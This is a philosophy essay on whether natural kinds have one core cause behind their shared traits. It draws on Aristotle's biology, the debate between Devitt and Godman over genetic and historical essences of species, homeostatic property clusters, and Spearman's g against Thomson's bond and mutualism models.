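We can still fit the trunk's length into a demonstration. Whatever breathes air, feeds in swamps and cannot leave the water quickly needs a long nostril. Elephants meet all three conditions, so they need a long nostril. The uniqueness requirement holds, since the length has the same cause in every elephant. But only the word "and" unites the three conditions in the middle term, and Aristotle rejected that sort of unity when he discussed definitions.

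Allan Gotthelf's "The Elephant's Nose" (1997) examines this passage at length. Grene (2000), in *Recent Work on Aristotelian Biology*, complains that his analysis reduces the passage to "non-explanatory nit-picking". She is too harsh, because a formal version makes it easy to see which premises are independent, but she is right that a syllogism shows little of how Aristotle connects the elephant's nose with its feet, weight and food. According to Connell, Thomas Johansen argues that such explanations often must refer to the particular species, because we can understand a part only through its relation to the animal's other parts.

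### Does the zoology follow the *Analytics*?

David Balme argued that Aristotle's *History of Animals*, a collection of zoological facts, was meant to record the ways animals differ, not to classify animals as scholars once thought. As Falcon recounts, Gotthelf and James Lennox added that Aristotle also looks for differences that go together and tries to state each one at the right level of generality. He wants a kind that includes every animal with the trait and no animal without it, just as he wanted broad-leaved plants rather than vines.

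The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one of the best examples for Lennox's side, which is breathing. Aristotle observes that all and only the animals that inhale and exhale have a lung, a windpipe and an oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach. In *On the Parts of Animals* III.3 he explains why the three go together. Air has to travel down a common tube before it divides and enters the lung, so the windpipe must have some length. This separates the stomach from the mouth, so food needs its own tube. Aristotle says that eating alone would not require an oesophagus, because the stomach could be right next to the mouth. The neck is there for the sake of the two tubes, and fish, which have no lung, have no neck. The explanation starts from breathing and covers both birds and land mammals.

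Lennox concludes that Aristotle carries out the programme of the *Analytics* in his zoology and enriches it, mainly by adding purposes and matter. G. E. R. Lloyd thinks Aristotle worked much more flexibly, and points out that the zoology does not supply the indemonstrable first premises that the programme requires. Grene shares this worry and adds that Lennox's own example, the fat around the kidneys, looks trivial once he puts it into a syllogism. Falcon accepts that Aristotle's causal explanations could in principle become demonstrations, but says they never do in practice.

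Lennox seems right about what Aristotle was looking for, and Lloyd about how far he got, but their dispute matters less than it seems to the question of a core. The elephant has a windpipe because it belongs with the animals that breathe, and it would ordinarily use its forefeet as hands because it belongs with the many-toed quadrupeds. Even if Lennox is right about everything, these groups only partly overlap, and each has its own explanation. Devin Henry calls Aristotle a pluralist and a realist about such groups, and holds that each has a real essence that corresponds to a cause. Pellegrin (2011), in *Logical difference and biological difference*, thinks that Aristotle's groupings depend on the purpose of the inquiry. There are more real essences on Henry's view than on Pellegrin's, but an elephant shares in several of them, and Henry's view does not derive them from one another.

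### The soul as cause of life

If a single cause explains all of an animal's parts, the obvious candidate is its soul. In *De Anima* II.1, Aristotle defines the soul as the first actuality of a natural body that potentially has life. This is roughly the body's capacity to carry on living, which is present even in sleep. In II.4 he calls the soul the cause of the living body in three ways: as the source of its changes, as what the body is for, and as its essence. It is the body's essence because, for a living thing, to be is to live, and the soul is the cause of living. Farhat (2025), in *Soul as Explanatory Cause of Life in Aristotle*, presents this as a demonstration in which life belongs to a living body because of its soul.

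So far, one cause explains one effect. But in II.2 Aristotle says living takes several forms, namely thought, perception, movement from place to place, and nutrition with growth and decay. Any one of these is enough for us to call something alive. Plants have only nutrition, while animals also have perception.

In *De Anima* II.3, Aristotle compares souls to geometrical figures, which form a series in which each member potentially contains the one before. A diagonal divides a quadrilateral into two triangles, and a soul that can perceive likewise contains the capacity for nutrition. Living things therefore do not all live in the same sense, but the senses are related, unlike those of "similar" when applied to figures and colours. A general definition of soul is possible, as it is for figure, but it will not describe what is distinctive of any particular soul. So he tells us to ask what the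 soul of each living thing is, whether it is a plant, a human being or a beast.

Farhat uses Christopher Shields's term "core-dependent homonymy" for words whose definitions differ from case to case but depend on one primary case. Aristotle's usual example, from *Metaphysics* IV.2, is "healthy". A diet is healthy because it preserves health, and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of health. The definitions differ, but both mention the health of the body. For mortal living things, nutrition is the primary form of life because it can exist without the other forms and they cannot exist without it.

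This account falls between one core cause and many separate ones. An animal that stops taking in food soon stops perceiving, so perception depends on nutrition. But nutrition does not explain why anything perceives, since plants take in food and do not perceive. Leaving movement aside, plants have only nutrition, animals also have perception, and human beings have both as well as thought. All living things therefore share nutrition, but perception and thought do not derive from it. The comparison with figures also fits here, because nobody can deduce the existence of quadrilaterals from the nature of a triangle.

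The parts of this arrangement are more closely connected than the things we call "healthy", such as a diet and a complexion, which have little to do with each other apart from their relation to health. They are also more closely connected than the lungs, weight and swamps that explain the elephant's trunk, since those do not form a series. But the arrangement explains less than a core cause would.

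Farhat defends the thesis that each effect has one cause. The capacity for nutrition is part of what an animal is, but it is incidental to explaining features that animals have because they perceive. The proper cause of those features is the perceptive soul. The argument works, but it saves the thesis by giving the shared capacity for nutrition no part in explaining whatever depends on perception.

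### Can the differentiae come from one core?

Someone who believes that each kind of animal has an explanatory core must derive the kind's many differentiae from one thing. *Metaphysics* VII.12 suggests that this one thing is the final differentia. This works along a single line of division, but Aristotle gives no example of a final differentia that contains an animal's feet, blood and mouth together. In *On the Parts of Animals*, he says that no single differentia can express the essence of a species.

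A more promising candidate is the activity for which the animal has its body. In I.5, Aristotle says that each part is for some action and the whole body is for "a certain complete action" (in the translation that Connell quotes). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a single complex activity, presumably living. David Charles's work gives a philosophical reason for this idea. He discusses animals directly in "Aristotle and the Unity and Essence of Biological Kinds" (1997), and in *Aristotle on Meaning and Essence* (2000) he argues that defining a kind and explaining its features are part of the same task. On his account, the essence is the cause that explains the kind's other features and also makes the kind a unity. In zoology, such a cause would have to be a purpose.

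If elephants had a purpose of this sort, it would show why the trunk, the feet and the lungs belong together. But Aristotle does not say in I.5 what the complete action is for any kind of animal. If it is just feeding, breathing and moving about in the way elephants do, it is only a single name for the same list. Connell notes that the later books contain no definitions of the essence of kinds, where we would expect to find such a purpose. The books also describe parts that do not seem to be for anything. She reports that Mariska Leunissen discusses several of these, some of which may harm the animal.

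The soul might supply the missing unity. Just as a square is one figure rather than a triangle with something attached, an animal's soul may be one thing whose capacities we distinguish only in thought. But the capacities in *De Anima* II are too general to explain the features that distinguish one kind of animal from another. Horses and eagles both perceive and feed, and those chapters don't explain how differences in their souls would give one hooves and the other feathers. In *On the Parts of Animals* I.1, Aristotle tentatively suggests that different parts of the soul cause growth, changes of quality and movement from place to place. Mary Louise Gill has argued that some of that discussion may be a debate with Platonists rather than his own view, but it is still hard to use as evidence that the soul is a single source.

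The other option is to let the essence contain several features. According to Connell, Michail Peramatzis includes bodily features such as being blooded or winged in the essence, and Henry holds that zoology aims to grasp the essences of species that are marked off by many differentiae. This option fits Aristotle's practice best, but it gives a single core cause only if the features are tightly connected, which neither account requires.

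Aristotle sometimes derives a feature from an animal's essence. In IV.9 he explains that one kind of octopus has a single row of suckers because its tentacles are too thin for two, and he traces this to the distinctive account of what that octopus is. This derivation is explicit but covers only the suckers. He goes further with birds in IV.12, arguing that they must have two feet because having blood and wings belongs to their essence, and blooded animals move by means of no more than four limbs. Two wings leave room for two feet. Having two feet thus follows from two other differentiae on the list, but having wings does not follow from having blood, and the four-limb rule also applies to horses.

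## The case for one core property behind each kind

Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020) argue in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* that a kind typically has a single "super-explanatory" property, which accounts for the many traits its members share, and that this property is the kind's essence. For animals, they look for it in ancestry, whereas Aristotle never named one thing from which an elephant's trunk, feet and lungs all follow. They accept that kinds are complicated, but think the complications have obscured the core that unifies most of them.

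The kinds in question are natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes as groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. Mill pointed out that white things share a colour but do not form a kind, and knowing that something is white tells us little else about it. If we know that something is made of silver, we can predict its melting point, how well it conducts electricity and how it reacts with acids. Mallozzi, in *Putting Modal Metaphysics First*, observes that generalisations about a kind cover all its members, including unexamined ones, and that there are many such generalisations, about very different things. She thinks this variety needs a special explanation.

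### From shared traits to a common cause

The argument has three steps:

1. The members of a kind share many traits, and these go together too reliably for chance.
2. The best explanation is a common cause, one property that produces all the traits.
3. That property is what makes something a member of the kind.

The argument does not apply to every familiar group, and its defenders don't need it to. "Jade", for example, is the name of two different minerals, so much of what we learn from a piece of one will not hold for the other.

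Mallozzi says it would be a "weird huge coincidence" if there were no reason why samples of silver are alike in so many ways. That seems right, but it shows only that there is some reason. Two traits can also go together because one causes the other, or because each helps to maintain the other, as in the property clusters that some philosophers prefer to essences. Mallozzi allows the common ground to be a property, a set of properties or a mechanism, but a set is a core only if something connects its members. Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks the properties of a kind form layered networks of causes. Mallozzi replies that such a network could still have a single root. It could, but we have to show this for each kind, and the improbability of a coincidence isn't enough to show it.

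In *Scientific Realism with Historical Essences*, Godman reports that Samir Okasha sees no reason to assume in advance that the property that decides membership in a kind also explains the traits its members share. She answers that we have reason to call a property essential only because it has explanatory power. She adds that explaining what all and only the members share already depends on where the kind's boundary lies.

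Mallozzi also concludes that silver might have been blue and dull if the light or the laws of nature had been different, but that nothing with a different atomic number could have been silver. Someone who distrusts essences can reject this conclusion and still accept that silver's traits have one cause.

### What a common cause does to a correlation

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave a statistical condition for common causes in *The Direction of Time* (1956). If C is the common cause of traits A and B, then

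P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

The vertical bar means "given". The condition is that, among things with C, those that have B are just as likely to have A as those that lack B. It can hold even if A and B tend to occur together overall. When it holds, philosophers say that C "screens off" A from B.

Suppose a box contains equal numbers of silver and iron samples. We give each sample two rough tests, one for high conductivity and one for resistance to rust. On each test, 90 per cent of the silver samples pass and 10 per cent of the iron ones do, and errors on one test are unrelated to errors on the other. Half of all the samples pass each test, so 25 per cent would pass both if the results were independent, but 41 per cent do. This correlation disappears once we sort the samples by metal, because 81 per cent of the silver samples pass both tests (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 per cent of the iron samples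 do (0.1 × 0.1), as we would expect from independent results within each metal.

If the condition holds both when C is present and when it is absent, the excess over chance is

P(A and B) − P(A) P(B) = P(C) P(not C) [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For the box, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, the gap between 25 and 41 per cent. The whole correlation comes from the difference C makes to each trait separately.

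A property can meet this condition without being a core, or even a common cause. If A caused C and C caused B, C would also screen off A from B. A list of separate causes can meet it too. Suppose C is "has a gene that guarantees a mane and a gene that guarantees uncloven hooves". Every animal with C has both traits, so both sides of Reichenbach's equation equal 1. But C is two causes joined by "and", and we still don't know why the two genes occur together. We can therefore use screening off to rule out a proposed core, but not to determine whether a property that passes is one thing or several.

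### Silver

Silver is the best case for a core property. Its atomic number is 47, so each atom has 47 protons in its nucleus. A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons, and the laws of quantum mechanics determine their arrangement. In silver, 46 electrons lie in filled layers and one lies outside them.

In a piece of silver, the outer electrons can move from atom to atom, so even a small voltage drives a current. These electrons are also the ones most involved in silver's chemical reactions. A silver nucleus holds its outer electron more tightly than a sodium nucleus does, which helps to explain why sodium reacts violently with water and silver does not. Conductivity and reactivity therefore both depend on the arrangement of the electrons, which in turn depends on the number of protons.

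Density has a partly different explanation. It depends on how heavy the atoms are and how closely they pack together. Protons supply less than half of a silver atom's mass, and neutrons supply nearly all the rest. Natural silver is a roughly even mixture of atoms with 60 neutrons and atoms with 62. A sample of only the heavier atoms would be about 2 per cent denser than a sample of only the lighter ones, although the two would conduct and react almost identically. Mallozzi notes that the number of neutrons has only a slight influence on chemical behaviour, and concludes that the atomic number is the main feature responsible. This is right for the chemistry but less so for density, because the atomic number limits how many neutrons a stable nucleus can have but does not fix the number.

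Even silver's conductivity depends on more than its atomic number. The atoms also have to form a metal. Silver nitrate contains atoms with 47 protons too, but it is a salt and barely conducts as a solid. Temperature also matters, since a hot silver wire conducts less well than a cold one. Mallozzi attributes silver's white shine partly to the light that reaches the earth, the laws of reflection, and the human eye and brain.

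Atomic number can explain the difference between silver and copper, but most of these conditions, like the oxygen in Mackie's house fires, can't, because they are the same for both metals.

Copper and gold, like silver, are excellent conductors with a single electron outside filled layers. Aristotle would probably object that silver's atomic number, 47, is too specific to explain why it conducts well, just as having two equal sides is too specific to explain why the angles of an isosceles triangle add up to 180 degrees. Mallozzi's solution is to recognise wider kinds, such as the group that contains copper, silver and gold, and to give each kind its own essential properties. The atomic number still explains why silver belongs to this group and why it conducts better than any other metal.

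Angioni's reading of Aristotle left open the possibility that a kind with ten characteristic traits has ten unconnected causes. For silver we can mostly rule this out, because we can trace the separate causes back to the number of protons. Changing that number would also change several traits together. With one more proton, silver would be cadmium, which is less dense, conducts less than a quarter as well and reacts differently with acids.

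### What unites a species

A horse has no obvious counterpart to an element's atomic number. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, describe a near consensus among philosophers of biology that species have no traditional essences, meaning intrinsic, unchanging properties that all and only their members have. Intrinsic properties are internal to the organism, unlike its relations to other things. The usual reason for rejecting such essences is that members of a species differ in their genes and traits, and the species changes over time. Okasha, in *Darwinian Metaphysics*, argues that the standard objections rule out only intrinsic essences, so a species might still have a relational one, such as a shared ancestry.

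Michael Devitt rejects the consensus and argues in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) that species have essences that are at least partly intrinsic and mostly genetic. He defends the view at length in *Biological Essentialism* (2023). His argument starts from ordinary generalisations, such as that Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African ones have two. To explain why a young Indian rhinoceros grows one horn, biologists have to mention something inside it that produces the horn in its environment, because a fact about its ancestors does not describe how the horn grows.

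Devitt answers the objection from variation by leaving it to biologists to discover the essence of a species, which he says need not be simple. He adds that biologists often tie a group to an underlying genetic structure, and reclassify it when they find large genetic differences between its populations. This reply makes his view hard to refute, but it weakens the case for a core. If an essence has to allow for every genetic variant within a species, it may be a long list of alternatives, like the geometer's "equilateral or isosceles or scalene".

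Historical essences accommodate variation better. For Godman, an animal is a tiger because of its place in a lineage, so a white tiger and a three-legged tiger are both tigers. She points out that much variation within a species is regular and heritable. In the deer that troubled Aristotle, for example, males with antlers and females without them have come down through the same lineage, and we can predict both in deer we have never seen.

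Okasha doubts that ancestry can support such predictions. If members of a kind share only a relation, they might differ widely inside, and what a thing does usually depends on what is inside it. Godman replies that members of a species do not differ very widely, because reproduction passes on most of their ancestors' features. On her account, genes and development explain how an individual comes to have those features, but they are not essential to the species.

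### Two different questions about horses

In a passage that Devitt quotes, Godman and colleagues object that his genetic essence is only a list. Some genetic material gives horses their manes, some gives them uncloven hooves, and some determines the shape of their heads. Each part explains its own trait, but nothing in the list explains why the parts are found together, so a correlation between traits has only been replaced by a correlation between genes. For them, the common cause is descent. Horses share these features because their ancestors had them, and reproduction is a kind of copying.

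Devitt accepts much of this. He had set out to explain why each horse develops a mane, hooves and so on, and he agrees that a list of genes doesn't explain why these traits go together in horses. But he thinks common ancestry is so far "just a gesture" towards an explanation. Horses share ancestors with zebras too, so common ancestry alone cannot explain what distinguishes a horse from a zebra. We have to add that the horse's ancestors had the genes for its particular set of traits. Having those genes is an intrinsic property, so Devitt concludes that the historical essence, once complete, includes an intrinsic part. In his own version, the history runs from organisms of one intrinsic kind to those of another until it reaches the species in question.

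Philosophers also dispute whether parents pass on only genes. Godman and Papineau, in *Species Have Historical Not Intrinsic Essences* (2020), point out that tigers raise tigers and zebras raise zebras, and claim that many characteristic traits could come from upbringing alone. Devitt calls this a big mistake, and he is surely right. Cuckoos raised in other birds' nests still develop as cuckoos. But his examples don't rule out the weaker claim that some traits depend on both genes and upbringing. A skilled forager, for instance, can teach her young what she knows. Because a lineage transmits both genes and upbringing, ancestry has an advantage over genes as the source of everything the members of a species share.

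### Is common descent a core or a label?

"Descended from horses" is more than a label for a list of traits, because knowing an animal's ancestry lets us predict traits that aren't on the list. The thylacine, an extinct marsupial, had a head and body much like a wolf's. Someone who classified it by its looks would have expected it to resemble wolves in other ways too, but someone who knew its ancestry would have correctly expected it to carry its young in a pouch, as kangaroos do. Godman and colleagues want an essence to support this kind of prediction about traits that nobody has yet examined.

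History does not explain the traits that members share in every kind. Khalidi gives the example of helium-4, much of which formed when two helium-3 nuclei combined and released two protons. Godman replies that helium atoms do not have to come from earlier helium atoms, whereas a new member of a species must come from existing members or close relatives. A horse gets its traits from its past, but a helium atom with a different past would behave in the same way.

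Even so, descent explains less about a horse than atomic number explains about silver. One of Godman and Papineau's examples, a seven-seat family car called the Vauxhall Zafira, shows why. Devitt says that the car's maker is irrelevant to why it suits a family, since it would suit one equally well if Ford had built it. But all Zafiras follow one original blueprint, which explains why the seven seats and a particular dashboard occur together in thousands of cars. The blueprint does not explain why the designers chose those features, and they may have had unrelated reasons for each.

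A lineage is similar, except that it has no designer. Horses have both manes and uncloven hooves because their parents had both. But the distant ancestors of horses had several toes on each foot, and the single hoof developed over millions of years. There is no reason to think the mane appeared at the same time or from the same cause. Each trait had its own mutations and its own reasons for spreading, and reproduction then preserved them together.

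Whether descent is the core therefore depends on what we want to explain. Descent explains why the same traits recur together in so many animals, since the animals belong to one lineage. But why the lineage has these traits rather than others has many explanations, which need not derive from one another. In the notation used for Mackie's fires, descent is the A in "AX or AY or AZ", and the separate histories of the traits are X, Y and Z, so there is a core plus specific causes. Godman and colleagues are right that descent explains the recurrence, but Devitt is right that it doesn't explain the particular traits. His intrinsic essence doesn't unify the explanation of those traits either, since the genes he adds to the history are still a list.

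Defenders of the historical view also have to say which ancestors count. Devitt understands Godman and colleagues to mean the founders of the species, such as the original tigers, and finds it implausible that those particular animals are essential. It does seem odd that tigers could not have existed if one of the founders had died young and another animal had taken its place. In her own article, Godman avoids this problem by following Marc Ereshefsky and taking the essence to be the whole path of the lineage, including the order of its mutations, rather than a starting point. She leaves out events that made no difference to the traits the species shares, such as some stillbirths. But we then need to know the traits before we can decide which events belong to the essence, and this brings her account closer to Devitt's than she intends.

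Considering what would happen if we changed silver or horses shows the difference between them more clearly than defining them does. Changing the number of protons in silver would alter its conductivity, density and chemistry together. No comparable change exists for a horse. If a breeder could remove a gene for the mane from the founding population, later horses would lack manes but probably still have hooves. Some genes affect several traits, so a change would not always be this isolated. But the only change sure to affect all of a horse's traits would be to replace its ancestors altogether, which amounts to replacing every trait at once.

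## The case for many causes with no core

Philosophers who deny that kinds need a core think kinds are normally like horses, whose traits can often change one at a time. They argue that several separate processes can keep a kind's traits together. Psychologists have also shown mathematically that traits can be correlated without a common cause. This may be the more damaging argument, because the case for a core infers a common cause from correlated traits.

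### Traits held together by several processes

In the late 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Members of such a kind tend to share a set of traits because one or more processes make those traits likely to occur together, though no single trait is required. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes a body that keeps itself in a stable state.

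Several processes keep the members of a species alike. Interbreeding spreads genes through the population, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and a shared way of life removes individuals that differ too much from the rest. A species can do without some of these. Many dandelions set seed without fertilisation, so they don't exchange genes, but they stay alike because each is a copy of its parent and they all face similar conditions.

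Suppose three processes, A, B and C, help to hold a kind together, and any two of them are enough. In Mackie's notation, this is "AB or AC or BC". No process appears in all three groups, so there is no core, although any two groups share one.

Boyd's account also allows for kinds with a core, because a single process may hold a cluster together. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson starts from the view that a disease has a super-explanatory property, the underlying disturbance in the body, which explains its symptoms, response to treatment and likely course. She argues that this disturbance is a mechanism, so diseases are homeostatic clusters too. We therefore can't infer how many causes something has from the fact that it is a property cluster.

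Counting the causes is also difficult. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type, always depends partly on convention. For example, petrol engines ignite their fuel with a spark, while diesel engines ignite it with air heated by compression. Someone explaining why cars need air can treat both engines as one type of mechanism, but a mechanic looking for a faulty spark plug has to distinguish them.

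Craver's point is a problem for both sides. If we draw a mechanism's boundary widely, interbreeding, inheritance and selection are all parts of one mechanism that maintains the species, so the species has a core. We can also draw boundaries narrowly and divide almost any core into several causes. Either way, our choice of boundary does not affect whether dandelions would stay alike if they stopped facing similar conditions.

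### Kinds as nodes in a causal network

Boyd's account fits living things better than it fits chemical elements, because no feedback process keeps gold at its usual density. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, therefore keeps the idea that causes tie a kind's properties together but drops the requirement for a stabilising mechanism. On his account, a kind has one or more core properties. These cause other properties, which cause further ones, usually with help from background conditions. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a kind is a point from which many arrows lead.

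The core itself may have several parts. For gold, Khalidi includes the atomic number, 79, and any one of several mass numbers (protons plus neutrons). With two possible mass numbers, the core would have the form Q1 & (Q2 or Q3). The atomic number is necessary but not sufficient, because a nucleus with 79 protons and the wrong number of neutrons soon breaks up. Khalidi concludes that a single property rarely gives rise to many others.

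Gold only weakly supports that conclusion. As with silver, the number of neutrons affects density more than chemistry. The neutrons' main role is to keep the atom stable long enough to have any chemistry.

Electrons are a better example because they all have the same charge, mass and spin, and physicists know of no deeper property that produces all three. Khalidi accepts that such properties may go together as a brute fact. If so, traits can be perfectly correlated without a common cause, or any cause at all, though he expects this only among the most fundamental entities.

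He also imagines a factory that makes identical plastic widgets on a billionaire's whim. The widgets have the same length, weight and material because they are made from the same blueprint. But these properties do not lead to any others, and the widgets have no purpose, so Khalidi denies that they form a natural kind. The blueprint is a common cause of the shared traits, just as descent is for horses. If he is right, a common cause is not enough to make a natural kind, because the properties must also be causally connected with one another. So he rejects essences but not cores, and he allows a core to consist of several properties.

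### Many ways to sort the same things

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends "promiscuous realism", the view that there are many legitimate ways to classify living things and that each can reflect real similarities. Botanists put onions and garlic in the same genus, while cooks have good reason to keep them apart. Biologists also define species in several ways, such as by interbreeding, ancestry or ecological role, and the resulting groups don't always match.

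This is a good argument against the idea that each organism has one essence that places it in its one true kind. It is much weaker against cores, since each classification may have its own core, as Henry believes Aristotle's overlapping groups of animals do. For example, shared ancestry explains why onions and garlic have similar flowers, and differences in their sulphur compounds help to explain why they taste different.

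Nanay (2011), in *Three Ways of Resisting Essentialism about Natural Kinds*, separates three essentialist claims: all and only the members of a kind share an essence, the essence causes their typical traits, and the essence explains those traits. Most critics deny the first claim, but Nanay thinks the third is easier to deny, at least in biology. He distinguishes a type of property, such as blackness, from its instances, such as the blackness of one car, and argues that types play no role in evolutionary explanations. On this view, a moth escapes a bird because of its own colour, and the colour that moths have in common adds nothing to the explanation.

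If types of property explain nothing, several shared causes explain no more than one does, so the argument rules out more than an opponent of cores should want. The argument is also hard to extend to medicine, because a doctor who gives paracetamol to a new patient with a fever relies on a type of cause that this patient shares with earlier patients.

### When belonging to a kind explains something

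Matthew Slater argues that a kind can be useful for prediction whatever holds it together. He compares a kind to a group of friends. If we see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, we can bet that Sarah and Tim are there too, without knowing what brought them. In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire agrees with Slater about prediction but thinks explanation also depends on how a kind's causes are arranged.

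Polymers are materials made of long chains of repeated units. The chains are so heavy that a polymer breaks down before it gets hot enough to evaporate. They also make polymers viscous and, through several intermediate steps, rigid. If we ask why a material won't turn into a gas, "because it is a polymer" gives one cause.

Lemeire takes a causal model of major depressive disorder from Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in which suicidal thoughts can come from a depressed mood or from feelings of guilt. We cannot tell from the diagnosis which of these is responsible in a particular patient. This would be true even if every patient had exactly the same symptoms, so the problem does not depend on how reliably the symptoms occur together.

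Lemeire draws a general rule from this, which he calls the causal homogeneity requirement. Belonging to a kind helps explain a trait only if the kind is associated with at most one cause of that trait. This resembles the weaker of Aristotle's two requirements, that an attribute has one cause within each kind of subject, except that Lemeire allows a kind to fail it. The rule seems slightly too strict, since knowing that the cause was either guilt or a depressed mood at least rules out other causes, such as the side effects of a drug. The rule also doesn't require a core, because a kind with ten traits and ten unrelated causes would satisfy it as long as each trait had the same cause in every case.

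The arrangement of causes also matters when we decide whether something belongs to a kind. Suppose trait P1 defines the kind and causes P2, which causes P3, which causes P4. If we find P3 and P4 without P2, we should suspect that something else caused P3. A list of traits that usually go together would not show why the absence of P2 matters so much.

### One general factor or ten thousand small causes

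People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a single general factor, g, which affects performance on every test. In its simplest form, his model is

score on test i = λᵢg + eᵢ

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ is whatever affects that test alone. If we put g and the scores on a scale with a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

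r = λ₁λ₂

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind contains N small processes, which he came to call bonds. People differ in the strength of each bond, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in any other. Each test draws on a random sample of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds sampled.

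Let test 1 use a share p₁ of the bonds and test 2 a share p₂, and let each bond have a variance of 1. The bonds are independent, so their variances add up, to Np₁ for test 1 and Np₂ for test 2. Only the bonds that both tests use contribute to the covariance. Random sampling should put a share p₁p₂ of all the bonds in both tests, so the covariance is Np₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

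r = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

With 10,000 bonds, a test that uses 64 per cent of them draws on 6,400, and one that uses 49 per cent draws on 4,900. About 3,136 bonds will be in both, and the correlation is 3,136/5,600, or 0.56. (The overlap varies slightly by chance, but this matters little when there are so many bonds.)

The two formulas agree whenever each loading is the square root of the corresponding share. Four tests with shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 would have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

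| Tests | Thomson's model | One-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

Spearman thought that equal values of r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ were evidence for g, because a single general factor should make these products equal. All three are 0.168 in the table, but Thomson's bonds produce this pattern just as well as g does.

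Thomson's model contains a quantity that behaves like g. Let G be the sum of all of a person's bonds. The correlation between G and test 1 is Np₁/√(Np₁ × N) = √p₁, which is also the test's loading on g. Holding G constant removes the correlation between any two tests, as holding a common cause constant would, although G is only the sum of ten thousand unrelated causes.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's theory, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, set out:

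- Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few bonds.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need similar processes, but scores on the two correlate only modestly. Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly.
- Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a general decline.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the findings behind these objections are robust. The objection about brain damage also assumes that the bonds for each ability are scattered around the brain. If they lie close together, damage in one place could impair one ability and spare the rest. The objections may still defeat Thomson's simplest model, but the correlations alone would not have told us that it was wrong.

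### Abilities that help one another

Thomson argued that tests correlate because they share processes. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, the mutualism model, in which abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

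The model comes from ecology. Suppose we measure the water quality and wildlife of several small lakes, and find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on all of them. A statistical analysis would give us a general factor for lakes. But a biologist could explain the pattern by the ways in which the parts of an ecosystem support one another. (Real lakes also contain a good deal of competition, as van der Maas and colleagues admit, so they would not show so simple a pattern.)

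If xᵢ is the level of ability i, the model says that it grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, which depends on such things as the brain systems it uses. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus whatever it has gained from the others.

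We can work out the correlations for four abilities that all help one another equally, with every Mᵢⱼ equal to 0.1. Assume that the limits Kᵢ vary equally from person to person and are uncorrelated. Solving the four equations shows that each final level is proportional to Kᵢ + bT, where T is the sum of the four limits and b is 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14. All four abilities contain the term bT, so they correlate:

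r = (2b + 4b²) / (1 + 2b + 4b²) ≈ 0.27

With eight abilities and links of the same strength, the correlation rises to about 0.61, so weak links can produce strong correlations if there are enough of them.

A one-factor model with four loadings of 0.52 gives the same correlation of 0.27. Van der Maas and colleagues state the general result that a mutualism model with equal links and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances.

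Gilles Gignac objects that if the correlations between abilities build up during development, they should be weak in young children, but he finds that g is stable from the age of three. According to van der Maas and colleagues, a later reply showed that his main premise is wrong. Whoever is right, evidence about development is better than correlations among adults, because the models can differ about how those correlations arise.

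### Symptoms that cause other symptoms

Denny Borsboom's *A network theory of mental disorders* (2017) applies a similar idea to psychiatry. Borsboom argues that the symptoms of depression cause one another and have no common cause, unlike the cough and chest pain caused by a lung tumour. Insomnia leads to fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, poor concentration leads to trouble at work, and worrying about work keeps the patient awake. A bereavement may start the process, but if the links are strong enough, the symptoms keep one another going long afterwards.

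Kendler and his co-authors take a related but broader view in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, describing disorders as fuzzy sets held together by networks of mechanisms that reinforce one another. These mechanisms operate at several levels, so they need not all be links between symptoms.

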